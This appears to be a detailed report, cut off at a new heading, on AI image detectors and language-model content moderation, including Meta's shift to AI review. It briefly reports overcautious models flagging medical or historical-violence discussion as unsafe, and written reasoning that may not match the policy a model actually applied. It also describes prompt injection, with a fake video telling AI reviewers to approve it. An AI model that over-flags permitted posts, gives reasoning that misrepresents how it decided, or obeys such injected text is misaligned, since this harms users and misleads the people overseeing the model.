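*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models, on 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The AI images had circulated online, many of them with false claims about events. The detectors caught between 15.5 and 66.5 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 49.5 per cent of the genuine ones. The detector that caught the most also wrongly flagged the most. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best balance, catching 60 per cent of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.57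 per cent of the genuine ones.

Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard. Such a picture can be false in the part that matters even if nearly every pixel is genuine. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found the same weakness when most detectors accepted as real an altered image, posted by the White House, of a woman arrested in Minneapolis.

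The text around an image also affected whether it was identified as AI-made. For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues tested both the original file, such as a screenshot of a post, and a version cropped to the picture. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 78 per cent of the originals but only 60 per cent of the crops, probably because cropping removed captions and visible watermarks. A platform using such a model could therefore reach different decisions about two copies of the same fake.

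Results from one collection of images may not hold for another. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from X and found false-positive rates of 15 to 31 per cent. One detector, B-Free, wrongly flagged 28 per cent of the genuine images from X but only 3 per cent of those in WildAIGC-Bench. Some of the X images labelled genuine were probably mislabelled, since a manual check agreed with only 92 per cent of the labels. But even if the other 8 per cent were all fakes that B-Free had caught, its false-positive rate would still be above 20 per cent.

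Image quality may explain much of the rest. The genuine images in WildAIGC-Bench came from sources such as credited news photographs, while the genuine images from X had been shared with misleading captions, and many may have been copied and compressed several times. A detector that a platform has tested on clean press photographs could make many more mistakes on what users upload.

Detectors also become outdated. Chrysidis and colleagues found that RINE, another of the six, caught 75 per cent of AI images posted in early 2023 but only 39 per cent of those from late 2025. False-positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the detectors mainly became worse at recognising newer fakes. Figures from such studies, including these, may be out of date within a year.

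Commercial tools vary just as much. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 79 deliberately difficult fakes and 21 genuine photographs. Neural Defend caught 99 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the genuine photographs. Hive, Sightengine and TruthScan flagged no genuine photographs but caught only 25 to 35 per cent of the fakes. With only 21 genuine photographs in the test, a tool that flagged none of them could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 13 per cent.

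Video seems harder to classify than still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial tools on 173 political videos from social media, and the tools classified 45 to 77 per cent of them correctly. Most of the videos were fake, so calling every video fake would have scored higher than any of the tools. On a platform where most videos are genuine, that strategy would mislabel most of them.

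### When most uploads are genuine

Suppose people upload a million realistic images and 1 per cent of them are AI-generated. A detector with the error rates of Gemini 3.8 Flash would catch 6,000 of the 10,000 AI images. It would also wrongly flag 1.57 per cent of the 990,000 genuine ones, or about 15,500, so only 28 per cent of its flags would be correct.

In general, if *a* is the share of uploads that are AI-generated, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

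share of flags that are correct = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

| AI share of uploads | AI images flagged | Genuine images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 15,684 | 4% |
| 1% | 6,000 | 15,543 | 28% |
| 10% | 60,000 | 14,130 | 81% |
| 30% | 180,000 | 10,990 | 94% |

Which row applies depends on where a platform uses the detector. About 11 per cent of the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues found by searching for risky topics were deepfakes, so most flags on similar posts might be correct. On a feed of holiday pictures, most of the same detector's flags could be wrong. A platform could reduce this problem by using detectors only to choose posts for human review, or only on subjects where fakes are common.

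As AI images become more common, a larger share of flags will be correct, but this does not help people who post real photographs. At a false-positive rate of 1.57 per cent, a photographer who posted one real photograph a day could expect about six false flags a year. If each flag reduced a photograph's reach, the photographer would have good reason to complain, however accurate the flags were overall.

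If 1 per cent of uploads are AI-generated, this detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1,500 for 90 per cent of its flags to be correct. A tester would need roughly 4,500 genuine images, with no false positives, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector's rate was that low. Each of the tests above that used independently verified photographs had less than a fifth of that number.

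### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

As the WITNESS cases showed, people often dismiss real footage as AI-generated, and a detector's false positive can seem to prove them right. In 2026, after false claims that an Iranian missile strike had killed or maimed Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, he posted a video of himself in a café. Users on X called it a fake, citing a 96.9 per cent probability of AI generation from Hive's detector. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a study by Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) for the news-rating company NewsGuard, reports that comparisons with other images of the café confirmed the video was authentic. A filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background and misled the detector.

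A detector's score usually does not reflect how many similar videos are genuine, so a score of 96.9 per cent does not necessarily mean that a video is almost certainly AI-made, as the base-rate calculation above shows.

Mistaking authentic footage for AI-generated content gives people a false belief about what happened, just as accepting a fabricated missile strike as real does. A platform can make the first mistake worse by labeling the footage as AI-generated, which gives official support to anyone who wants to deny the event. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce such errors, but the detector would miss more fakes.

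Blachez and colleagues tested five detection tools on 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war. The tools were wrong in ten of 75 judgements (13 per cent). ScamAI wrongly flagged six photographs, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes, though Hive did misjudge the Netanyahu video. Someone who tried all five tools could therefore have found false support for calling at least six of the photographs (40 per cent) fake.

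They also made two edited versions of each photograph. For one, they asked an AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. The detectors flagged between 27 and 93 per cent of these lightly edited pictures. For the other, they changed what the picture showed, for example by making a missile hit a ship. AI or Not caught all 15 of these, while Sightengine caught five.

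Meta's disclosure rule exempts background blur and colour correction. If Meta relied on a detector that flags light edits, it would penalise pictures that its own rule allows. At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Some of that disagreement was about what counts as AI-generated, which whoever writes the rule has to decide.

Content Credentials could help authenticate genuine footage, because some cameras now sign pictures when they take them. Few phone videos of an air strike are likely to carry such a signature yet, and uploading may remove it, so reviewers cannot treat a missing signature as a sign of fabrication. They may have to compare the footage with other pictures of the same place, as people did with the café video, and that takes longer than running a detector.

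## How far human reviewers and AI moderators agree

Once a platform knows that a video is AI-made, a person or a model still has to decide what the policy requires. Most research on how often such decisions agree uses text comments, not images or video. Judging a comment rarely requires working out whether it is fabricated, so agreement about synthetic media could well be lower.

### Disputes among Reddit moderators

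Volunteer moderators run Reddit's communities, or subreddits, and approve or remove comments under each community's own rules. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.3 million approvals and removals from five years of public logs in 24 subreddits. They counted a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, made conflicting decisions about it. In one typical sequence, a bot removed a comment because of a banned word, one person restored it and another removed it again.

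Disputed comments accounted for 13.5 per cent of all actions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one in seven cases. Disputed comments made up a smaller share of all comments, because each received at least two actions. About 578,000 actions concerned disputed comments, so at most 289,000 of the roughly 3.7 million comments were disputed, or about one in 13.

Moderators might have disagreed about the other 12. Most comments had only one recorded action, so nobody knows what a second moderator would have decided. A moderator who agrees with a colleague has little reason to act, so the logs record disagreement much more reliably than agreement. Measuring agreement properly would require several moderators to judge the same comments without seeing one another's decisions.

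Going by the reasons moderators gave, trolling accounted for almost 10 per cent of disputed comments but 5 per cent of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one subreddit join in disrupting another, were also more common among disputed comments. Spam and formatting violations were more common among undisputed ones. This fits the distinction between rules and standards, since a moderator can count the characters in a title but has to guess a person's motives to identify a troll. However, the logs contained usable reasons for only 594,000 comments, about one in six.

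In many disputes, people were just correcting crude software. One filter, looking for the letters "tren", removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". It is unclear how many disputes were of this kind, because Alipour and colleagues report two figures that are hard to reconcile. They found that bots were involved in 46 per cent of disputed activity, but also that 87 per cent of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person. Their logs end in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can learn little about today's AI moderators from the bots' mistakes.

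Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had been moderating for 51 days longer, on average, than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But they treat the last decision on each comment as the correct one, and a senior moderator may have the last word because of status. The subreddits had volunteered to publish their logs, and many were about politics or other controversial subjects, so disputes may be less common elsewhere on Reddit.

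### Agreement among trained reviewers

In the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, two annotators looked for deepfakes and agreed with kappas of 0.59 to 0.69. If two people each flag one post in ten, a kappa of 0.6 means they disagree on about 7 per cent of posts. If each flags half the posts, the same kappa means they disagree on 20 per cent. The annotators shared a definition of a deepfake, which is probably easier to apply than a standard such as "particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public".

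Kappas for platforms' professional reviewers are hard to find. In *Precision* (2025), Meta explains how it estimates the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Reviewers label a sample of the posts it acted on as violating or not. Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. The share of these posts that needed a third person would directly measure how often reviewers disagree, but Meta does not give it.

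A third reviewer also doesn't settle what a vague rule means. If 70 per cent of reviewers would call a post a violation, two picked at random will disagree 42 per cent of the time. If a third reviewer breaks ties, the panel will call the post harmless about 22 per cent of the time. Meta could therefore record the same enforcement action as correct or mistaken depending on who reviewed it.

People also disagree about abusive text, especially when the abuse is subtle. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on abuse detection, including ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit toxic statements. ToxiGen's annotators agreed only moderately about which statements were harmful. Yao, Foo and Binnewies (2024) found that people's psychological traits affected how many messages they considered harmful. This is an example of level noise,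 in which some people are consistently stricter than others.

### How an AI moderator applies a written policy

Older moderation software learned to recognise violations from thousands of labelled examples. A platform can instead give a language model the policy itself, in ordinary language, in a prompt that also contains the post and instructions for answering. The model returns a decision, often with an explanation. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this approach policy-as-prompt in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. The platform can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model designed to work this way with whatever policy a developer writes.

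For a disputed war video, the prompt might include Meta's definition of a High Risk AI label, frames from the video, its caption and the results of a metadata check. If the prompt omits the fact-check that debunked similar footage, the model may have no more information than a reviewer who has not read the fact-check.

Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on 24,000 of the Reddit comments, half of them disputed. They gave each model the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked it to approve or remove the comment. They then compared its answers with the moderators' final decisions using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to approvals and removals. A model that always matched the moderators would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

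| Type of comment | Score of the best model, Llama 70B |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, handled only by people | 0.61 |
| Disputed, with a bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed between people | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, with a bot involved | 0.51 |

On comments that people had disagreed about, the best model did hardly better than guessing. Alipour and colleagues concluded that such comments are inherently harder to judge, so more capable models may not be enough. They based this partly on a measure called pointwise V-information, which shows how much a comment's text helps a trained model predict the moderators' decision:

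PVI = log₂ p(decision given the text) − log₂ p(decision without the text)

If the model gives the correct decision a probability of 50 per cent without the text and 80 per cent with it, the score is about 0.68. If the text misleads the model and lowers the probability from 50 to 25 per cent, the score is −1. Disputes between people generally scored lower than comments that people handled without dispute.

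The models' poor results do not prove that the disputed comments were inherently hard, because the score depends on which model is used and what context it is given. Almost 40 per cent of the comments were in the logs because moderators had put a whole conversation under review, so a particular comment's wording may have had little to do with the decision. The models were not given the rest of the conversation. They also scored 0.51 on comments that a bot had handled without any dispute, so human disagreement cannot be the only reason for their poor results. The six models included GPT-5 Mini and others that are now well behind the best available, and a newer model given the full conversation might do better.

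But there is a limit to how much better any model could do. If the outcome of a dispute depended on which moderator acted last, even a model that understood the comment and the rules perfectly could not predict it reliably.

### Whether a model repeats its own decision

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer and can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. If it gives "label this video" a 70 per cent chance, two runs on the same video will disagree 42 per cent of the time. Two people drawn at random from a pool in which 70 per cent favour a label would disagree equally often.

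Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then picks the most probable answer, so it should normally give the same decision each time. Alipour and colleagues did this where they could, but GPT-5 Mini did not offer the setting. Setting the temperature to zero does not make close cases any clearer. If the model has a 51 per cent probability of labelling a video, it will normally label it every time, but a trivial change to the caption might reverse the decision.

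Kath and colleagues list the randomness of model outputs as one obstacle to using models for moderation. They also describe LLM-Mod, a system that was good at finding the problematic parts of a text but could be inconsistent in its verdicts. Neither point shows how often a current model would give different verdicts on the same fabricated video. A platform could easily measure this by running the same posts through its model several times.

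A model that gives consistent decisions today may give different ones after an update. Kath and colleagues cite work by Pozzobon and others on Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. Its scores changed enough over time to alter the rankings of language models evaluated with it. Meta has also changed its moderation models. It had been using Google's Gemini but told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Two identical posts could therefore get different decisions before and after the switch, even if the Community Standards stayed the same.

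### Whether equally accurate models agree

Two models that each decide 95 per cent of posts correctly can still disagree on up to 10 per cent of them, just as two human reviewers can. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that toxicity-detection models with similar overall accuracy classified the same content differently, and that even the random starting point for training could affect which posts a model flagged. A user's post might therefore stay up or come down because of a choice unrelated to the policy.

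Some differences between models are more systematic. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), as summarised by Kath and colleagues, found that models trained mainly to follow instructions flagged too little abuse, while models trained further on human feedback flagged too much. Both patterns held across several datasets and prompts. The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so current models may behave differently, but a company's training method could still make its model stricter or more lenient.

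Models can also differ in what they flag. When Horych and colleagues (2025) had several models label media bias, the models showed different political leanings. Two models could therefore flag the same number of political fakes but not the same ones. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein described this kind of disagreement in people as pattern noise.

The nearest comparison for synthetic media is NewsGuard's test, in which five detection tools seldom all agreed. They only had to decide whether AI had made or altered an image, while a High Risk AI label also requires judgements about deception and public importance, on which models could also disagree.

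### Wording and language

A model's decisions should depend on how a policy is worded. Kath and colleagues report that a precise definition of doxing (publishing someone's private information without consent) made different models' decisions more consistent.

But models also respond to wording that should not matter. Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) found that the same model could call an implicitly abusive sentence harmful under one prompt template and neutral under another. Research on models that judge the safety of AI-generated answers found that an apology could make an answer seem safer than it was. If moderation models responded similarly, a caption apologising for a shocking video might influence the decision about it.

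Kath and colleagues do not give a figure for how often decisions change with the language of a post. Neumann and colleagues note that models perform worse on non-English text, but expect this problem to shrink. Meta (2026) announced that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas its earlier technology covered about 80 languages. But a model that works in a language can still misjudge posts that depend on local jokes or politics, so Meta would need to publish error rates for each language to show that its decisions are equally reliable across languages.

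### Whether it is enough to give a model the rules

Neumann and colleagues argue that a written policy cannot fully control a model, partly because the policy is only one layer in what they call a prompt stack. In this stack, the model developer's instructions normally take priority over the platform's. People can also attack the model with prompt injection, which is text meant to override its instructions. For example, someone might add a line to a fabricated video telling any AI reviewer to approve it.

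Another objection is that moderation involves more than applying a written policy. Moderators discuss difficult cases, learn how a community's norms are changing and hear appeals, and their experience can influence the next version of the policy. A platform that rewrites its policy for a model and stops asking people to apply it may lose that knowledge. Neumann and colleagues add that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision, and they conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

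Their paper reports no experiments, but the survey by Kath and colleagues supports parts of its argument. The changes caused by different prompt templates show that the same rule can lead to different decisions. The survey also describes general-purpose models that treated discussions of medicine or historical violence as unsafe, apparently because their developers had trained them to be cautious. Such a model might flag real war footage because it is violent, even if the policy covered only AI-generated video.

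The survey also describes systems that do more than put a policy in a prompt, such as models trained specifically for moderation, like Meta's Llama Guard, and models that can look up relevant guidance while examining a post. The critique is strongest against a platform that gives its rules to a general-purpose model and does little else. Neumann and colleagues object that prompts cannot guarantee how a model will behave, but the Reddit disputes show that human moderators offer no guarantee either. A platform has to compare how many mistakes models and human moderators make, and how easily it can find and correct them.

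Keeping people in charge may also help less than Neumann and colleagues hope. According to research in the survey, fluent explanations can lead moderators to accept a model's wrong decisions, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. A reviewer who approves a video as satire after reading the model's persuasive explanation adds little independent judgment.

Models can't be held responsible for their decisions, but the companies that use them can. Meta has to follow an Oversight Board ruling on a post whether a person or a model made the original decision. Users need a way to challenge the decision and someone with the authority to change it, and platforms that use automated review can provide both.

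### Meta's move to AI review

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for content enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after the system had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the riskiest and most important decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

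The change soon seemed to be happening faster than that. According to heise, the *Financial Times* reported in June that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the same plan, but the 90 per cent in its headline refers to review tasks, not jobs. Meta will still cut jobs, starting with contractors whose agreements it does not renew.

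The *Financial Times* reported that the change could save Meta billions of dollars, but Meta denied that cost was the main reason and cited better quality. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, an insider told the newspaper that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout. Heise adds that employees complained of inadequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputed.

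Employees made similar complaints to the *Guardian* in November, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had lost much of their staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams about a problem found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta now found it much harder to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

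Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer systems made on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and found 10 per cent more actual violations. It added that users could appeal decisions they thought were wrong.

The employees' accounts help explain how mistakes happen and why they persist, but not how common they are. Staff who handle complaints mostly see decisions that went wrong, and they may also worry about losing their jobs. Meta has much more data, but it has an interest in presenting the change as a success and has published few details of its tests.

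### What "13 per cent fewer mistakes" leaves open

Meta does not define "mistake". The term could cover only harmless posts wrongly flagged, or missed violations as well. Suppose human reviewers examine 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules, and they catch 800 of these and wrongly flag 80 harmless posts. An AI system that finds 10 per cent more violations would catch 880, but readers cannot work out how many harmless posts it would wrongly flag without knowing what Meta counts as a mistake.

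| | Human reviewers | AI, if only wrong flags count as mistakes | AI, if missed violations also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 80 | 70 | 124 |
| All errors | 280 | 190 | 244 |

Both versions of the AI system are consistent with Meta's two percentages, but under the broader definition the system could wrongly flag 55 per cent more harmless posts than human reviewers did. Meta's phrase "when enforcing against violating content" suggests the narrower definition but does not confirm it.

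Measuring a model's accuracy also requires someone to decide which answers are correct. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares its models' decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". This is a sensible test for obvious scams, but for disputed satire it measures whether the model agrees with Meta's own experts. Meta's specialists thought that the fake video of the Scottish councillor could stay up without a label, whereas the Oversight Board ordered its removal. Meta's test would have counted a model that left the video alone as correct, even though the Board disagreed.

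Meta and its employees could both be right, because AI can make fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall but more on difficult posts. In a hypothetical example, human reviewers make 900 mistakes on routine spam and scams and 100 on posts that depend heavily on context, such as political satire. AI makes 720 mistakes on the routine posts and 150 on the others. Its total of 870 is 13 per cent lower than the human total, but it makes 50 per cent more mistakes on the posts that need the most judgement.

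Meta's announcements omit the number of posts in the test behind the 13 per cent figure, the languages and policies it covered, and how many mistakes the human reviewers made. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly nine in every 100 enforcement actions on Facebook were mistaken. If human reviewers had that error rate, 13 per cent fewer mistakes would still leave nearly eight in every 100 actions. But the precision figures combine decisions by people and software, so they cannot be used to compare the two.

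Most of the results Meta has published for particular policies concern other kinds of content. One system found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. A third reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80 per cent. Celebrity impersonation is closer to the fake endorsement by Ronaldo, but the system worked by examining signs such as profile details and posting patterns. None of these results shows how well AI can judge whether a fabricated video materially deceives the public.

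Meta's policy team still applies the High Risk labels, so the move to AI may not directly change those decisions. But it could change which posts the team sees if AI systems handle the reports and select which ones to escalate. A model that misclassifies a realistic fake as satire might close every report about it before a specialist reviews the post.

### One model instead of thousands of reviewers

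An AI model can be more consistent than human reviewers and still make more mistakes. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 similar fakes that all need a label under its policy, and 70 per cent of its reviewers would recognise this. The reviewers will label about 700, and any two fakes have a 42 per cent chance of being treated differently. A single model that replaces the reviewers will label all 1,000 if it applies the policy correctly, but if it misapplies the policy it may label none, making 1,000 mistakes instead of about 300.

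The model could learn its misreading from people. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise. If those reviewers often read "they" as "some refugees", as Meta's specialists did in the councillor case, a model might learn to allow similar statements wherever Meta used it. Kath and colleagues raise a related concern, algorithmic monoculture, in which the outlook reflected in one dominant model influences moderation norms worldwide.

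Appeals are less useful when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the example, a human reviewer misses the need for a label 30 per cent of the time. If a user appeals and an independent second reviewer is equally likely to miss it, only 9 per cent of the fakes remain unlabelled after both reviews. By contrast, the same model, given the same prompt and information, will usually repeat its first mistake. Constantin's report that AI often handles appeals over mistaken account bans is therefore worrying, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people on average.

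Uniform moderation also changes how people can evade a platform's rules. If one model judges every copy of a fake alike, people can no longer upload several copies and hope that one reaches a lenient reviewer. But once somebody finds a caption or an edit that gets past the model, they can use it again and tell others.

A platform may be able to correct a shared mistake everywhere at once. An auditor could find a consistent misreading with a few dozen well-chosen test posts, and a change to the prompt might fix it within hours. Correcting the same misreading among thousands of human reviewers would mean retraining them and checking that they had all understood. But faults can spread just as quickly. In late 2025, Meta found that a bug had briefly more than doubled the number of posts it wrongly acted against. Meta did not link the bug to an AI moderator, but a fault in any widely used system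 can affect many posts before anyone notices.

In March 2026, Meta said that it was also starting to use AI to help measure how common prohibited content was. Its next report credited language models with reducing the share of Facebook views that involved adult nudity or sexual activity from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent. The improvement may be real, but if a platform uses similar models to remove posts and to label the samples for its estimates, the estimates will leave out any violation that both miss. Having people independently label part of each sample would help to expose these shared errors, provided that the platform also published how often those people disagreed with one another.

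## Tests of ways to make rules easier to apply consistently

When reviewers read the same policy differently, a platform can add detail to the policy, reword it, tell reviewers how to interpret it, show them past decisions or send hard cases to a group. Researchers have tested versions of all of these, mostly on hateful, sexual or abusive posts, and have measured accuracy more often than agreement between reviewers. Reviewers in these experiments never judged whether a fabricated video would deceive the public, so the results apply to Meta's High Risk labels only by analogy.

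### Fuller instructions and worked examples

The social network Bluesky has a moderation policy of about 3,000 words. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that policy vision-language models need. They collected 4,000 posts: 1,000 at random, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, 1,000 unlabelled posts similar to those, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post, and a third settled the remaining disagreements.

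The researchers gave some models only Bluesky's label definitions, which total 242 words. They gave others the definitions plus the reasons behind the policy, detailed enforcement rules, or both. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers wrote the detailed rules largely from the documentation of Hive, whose classifier Bluesky uses.

The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and improved the models' F1 scores by up to 25 per cent. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and 1 is perfect.) Most pairs of models also agreed more often with the detailed rules. The reasons alone made little difference, and they sometimes slightly reduced agreement on posts that resembled known violations. In this experiment, a longer policy helped when the extra text specified what each label covered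 and excluded.

With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.60 on the random posts, while Bluesky's system scored 0.22. But only about 27 of those 1,000 posts broke the rules. Gemini caught about 18 of them and flagged about 15 harmless posts, while Bluesky's system caught about three and flagged no harmless posts. A platform that worried most about wrongful labels might prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower score.

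The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with examples, giving the models ten past decisions for each label. Typical examples worked about as well as the full policy for the best model, which scored 0.59, but they made the commercial models about three times as expensive to run. Choosing the examples most similar to each post worked worse. Across ten models, the false-positive rate on random posts was 28.7 per cent with similar examples and 13.6 per cent with typical ones. This is probably because the prompts contained ten examples for every type of violation but only ten safe posts, so most of the examples shown with a harmless post were violations that resembled it.

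Majumdar and colleagues then examined why two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, disagreed about posts that Bluesky had labelled. They asked each model to quote the parts of the policy that supported its decision. The models cited similar rules about equally often when they agreed (rank correlation 0.82), but less so when they disagreed (0.58). In disputes about whether a post was rude or harmless, Gemma tended to quote the definition of rudeness, while Qwen quoted the exceptions for harsh criticism and undirected swearing. Drafters could start by stating more precisely when these exceptions override the definition.

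The models also ignored much of the text. Of the policy's 177 rules, 40 per cent appeared in neither model's justifications.

Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute. They could choose either model, both or neither, and their kappa was only 0.27. The disputes were unusually hard cases, and agreement about the policy was higher overall, with a kappa of 0.813 when the researchers labelled the whole collection. Still, the low agreement on disputes means that a platform cannot settle them reliably by asking one person which model is right.

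### Policies written for literal application

A model may decide a case from its general sense of what is offensive, regardless of the policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to avoid this by giving it the same comments under contradictory policies. A comment could break a strict hate speech policy but comply with a permissive one, so the model had to read the policy to answer correctly.

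This training required policies that gave clear answers. To write them, the researchers drafted a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. They used an AI labelling tool to apply both versions to the same comments. People reviewed the comments whose labels differed and revised the policy. The researchers repeated this until the two versions gave closely matching labels, with an F1 score above 0.9.

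A platform could use the same procedure to find weak wording in a policy before reviewers see it. If "likely to mislead" and "likely to give a false impression" produced different labels for the same videos, the drafters would know to define the idea more precisely. But matching labels would show only that one AI tool applies both versions the same way, and people might still disagree.

CoPE has nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and runs on a single graphics processor. Its F1 scores generally matched or exceeded those of GPT-4o, a much larger model that is now well behind the best available.

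| Type of content | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, researchers' own test | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside test | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

The two models tied on the outside test, which is the fairest comparison because the researchers used much the same method to label their own tests as their training data. CoPE did worst on harassment, and Chakrabarti and colleagues could not tell whether the category was inherently difficult or their labels were inconsistent.

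CoPE's evaluation covered only English text and deliberately excluded policies that required a reviewer to judge whether a claim was true or what its author intended. Meta's High Risk test requires a judgement about deception, so CoPE's results do not show that a model could apply that test. The method may suit narrower questions, such as whether a caption describes a clip as real.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for the same purpose but trained it differently. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the approach came from Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements about policies. OpenAI later added ready-written policies for the model, so different developers can start from the same text (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026).

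OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies to each text and were counted as correct only if they matched the expert answer on all of them. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, was correct on 46.3 per cent of texts, compared with 32.5 per cent for the model it came from and 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. The score is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If the model's errors were independent, 46.3 per cent would mean about 77 per cent accuracy on each policy if there were three, but about 93 per cent if there were ten.

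OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still do better than the model. It also warned that the model's written reasoning might describe a different policy from the one it was given, so a reviewer who checks only the reasoning could fail to notice that the model had misread the policy. Safety reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of total computing in some of OpenAI's launches, so the company uses smaller classifiers to choose which content receives it.

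### Rewriting a rule or fixing how to read it

Legal systems reduce disagreement partly by telling judges how to read a law. In one study, He and colleagues tried this with AI. They adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and asked five open-weight models whether chatbot replies complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the replies.

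For the five most disputed rules, the researchers told all the models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tried 12 methods on 5,000 conversations. For every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no method. But no method worked equally well for every rule. Many methods reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with a rule about wanting humanity to benefit.

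This remedy adds only a few lines to a prompt, but the choice of method can change the result. A narrow or a broad reading of a rule could make models consistent in how they treat news programmes that debunk fakes, but the two readings would lead to opposite decisions. The platform therefore has to decide which outcome it wants before it chooses a method.

In a separate experiment, He and colleagues had a model rewrite five disputed rules. To measure disagreement, they had a single judge model apply each rule using all 12 methods. The disagreement score is 0 if all 12 verdicts match, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. The rewrites reduced the average score by 72 to 95 per cent on conversations the rewriting model had not seen.

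One original rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty. The new version only prohibited promoting or condoning them, and disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The change probably helped because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A reply that gives a recipe, for example, doesn't oppose torture, so it may or may not comply with the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one. The rewrite reduced disagreement by removing a duty to speak out, which a drafter might have wanted to keep.

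The researchers asked seven people whether the rewrites had changed the rules' meaning, and selected versions that most of the seven thought had not changed it substantially. This check is essential because software that only minimises disagreement could reach a perfect score with a rule that permits everything.

Under another rewrite, the model had to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033, although people could argue about which actions do that. The single judge model evidently applied one interpretation consistently, but different models or human reviewers might each apply a different one.

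### Past decisions as precedents

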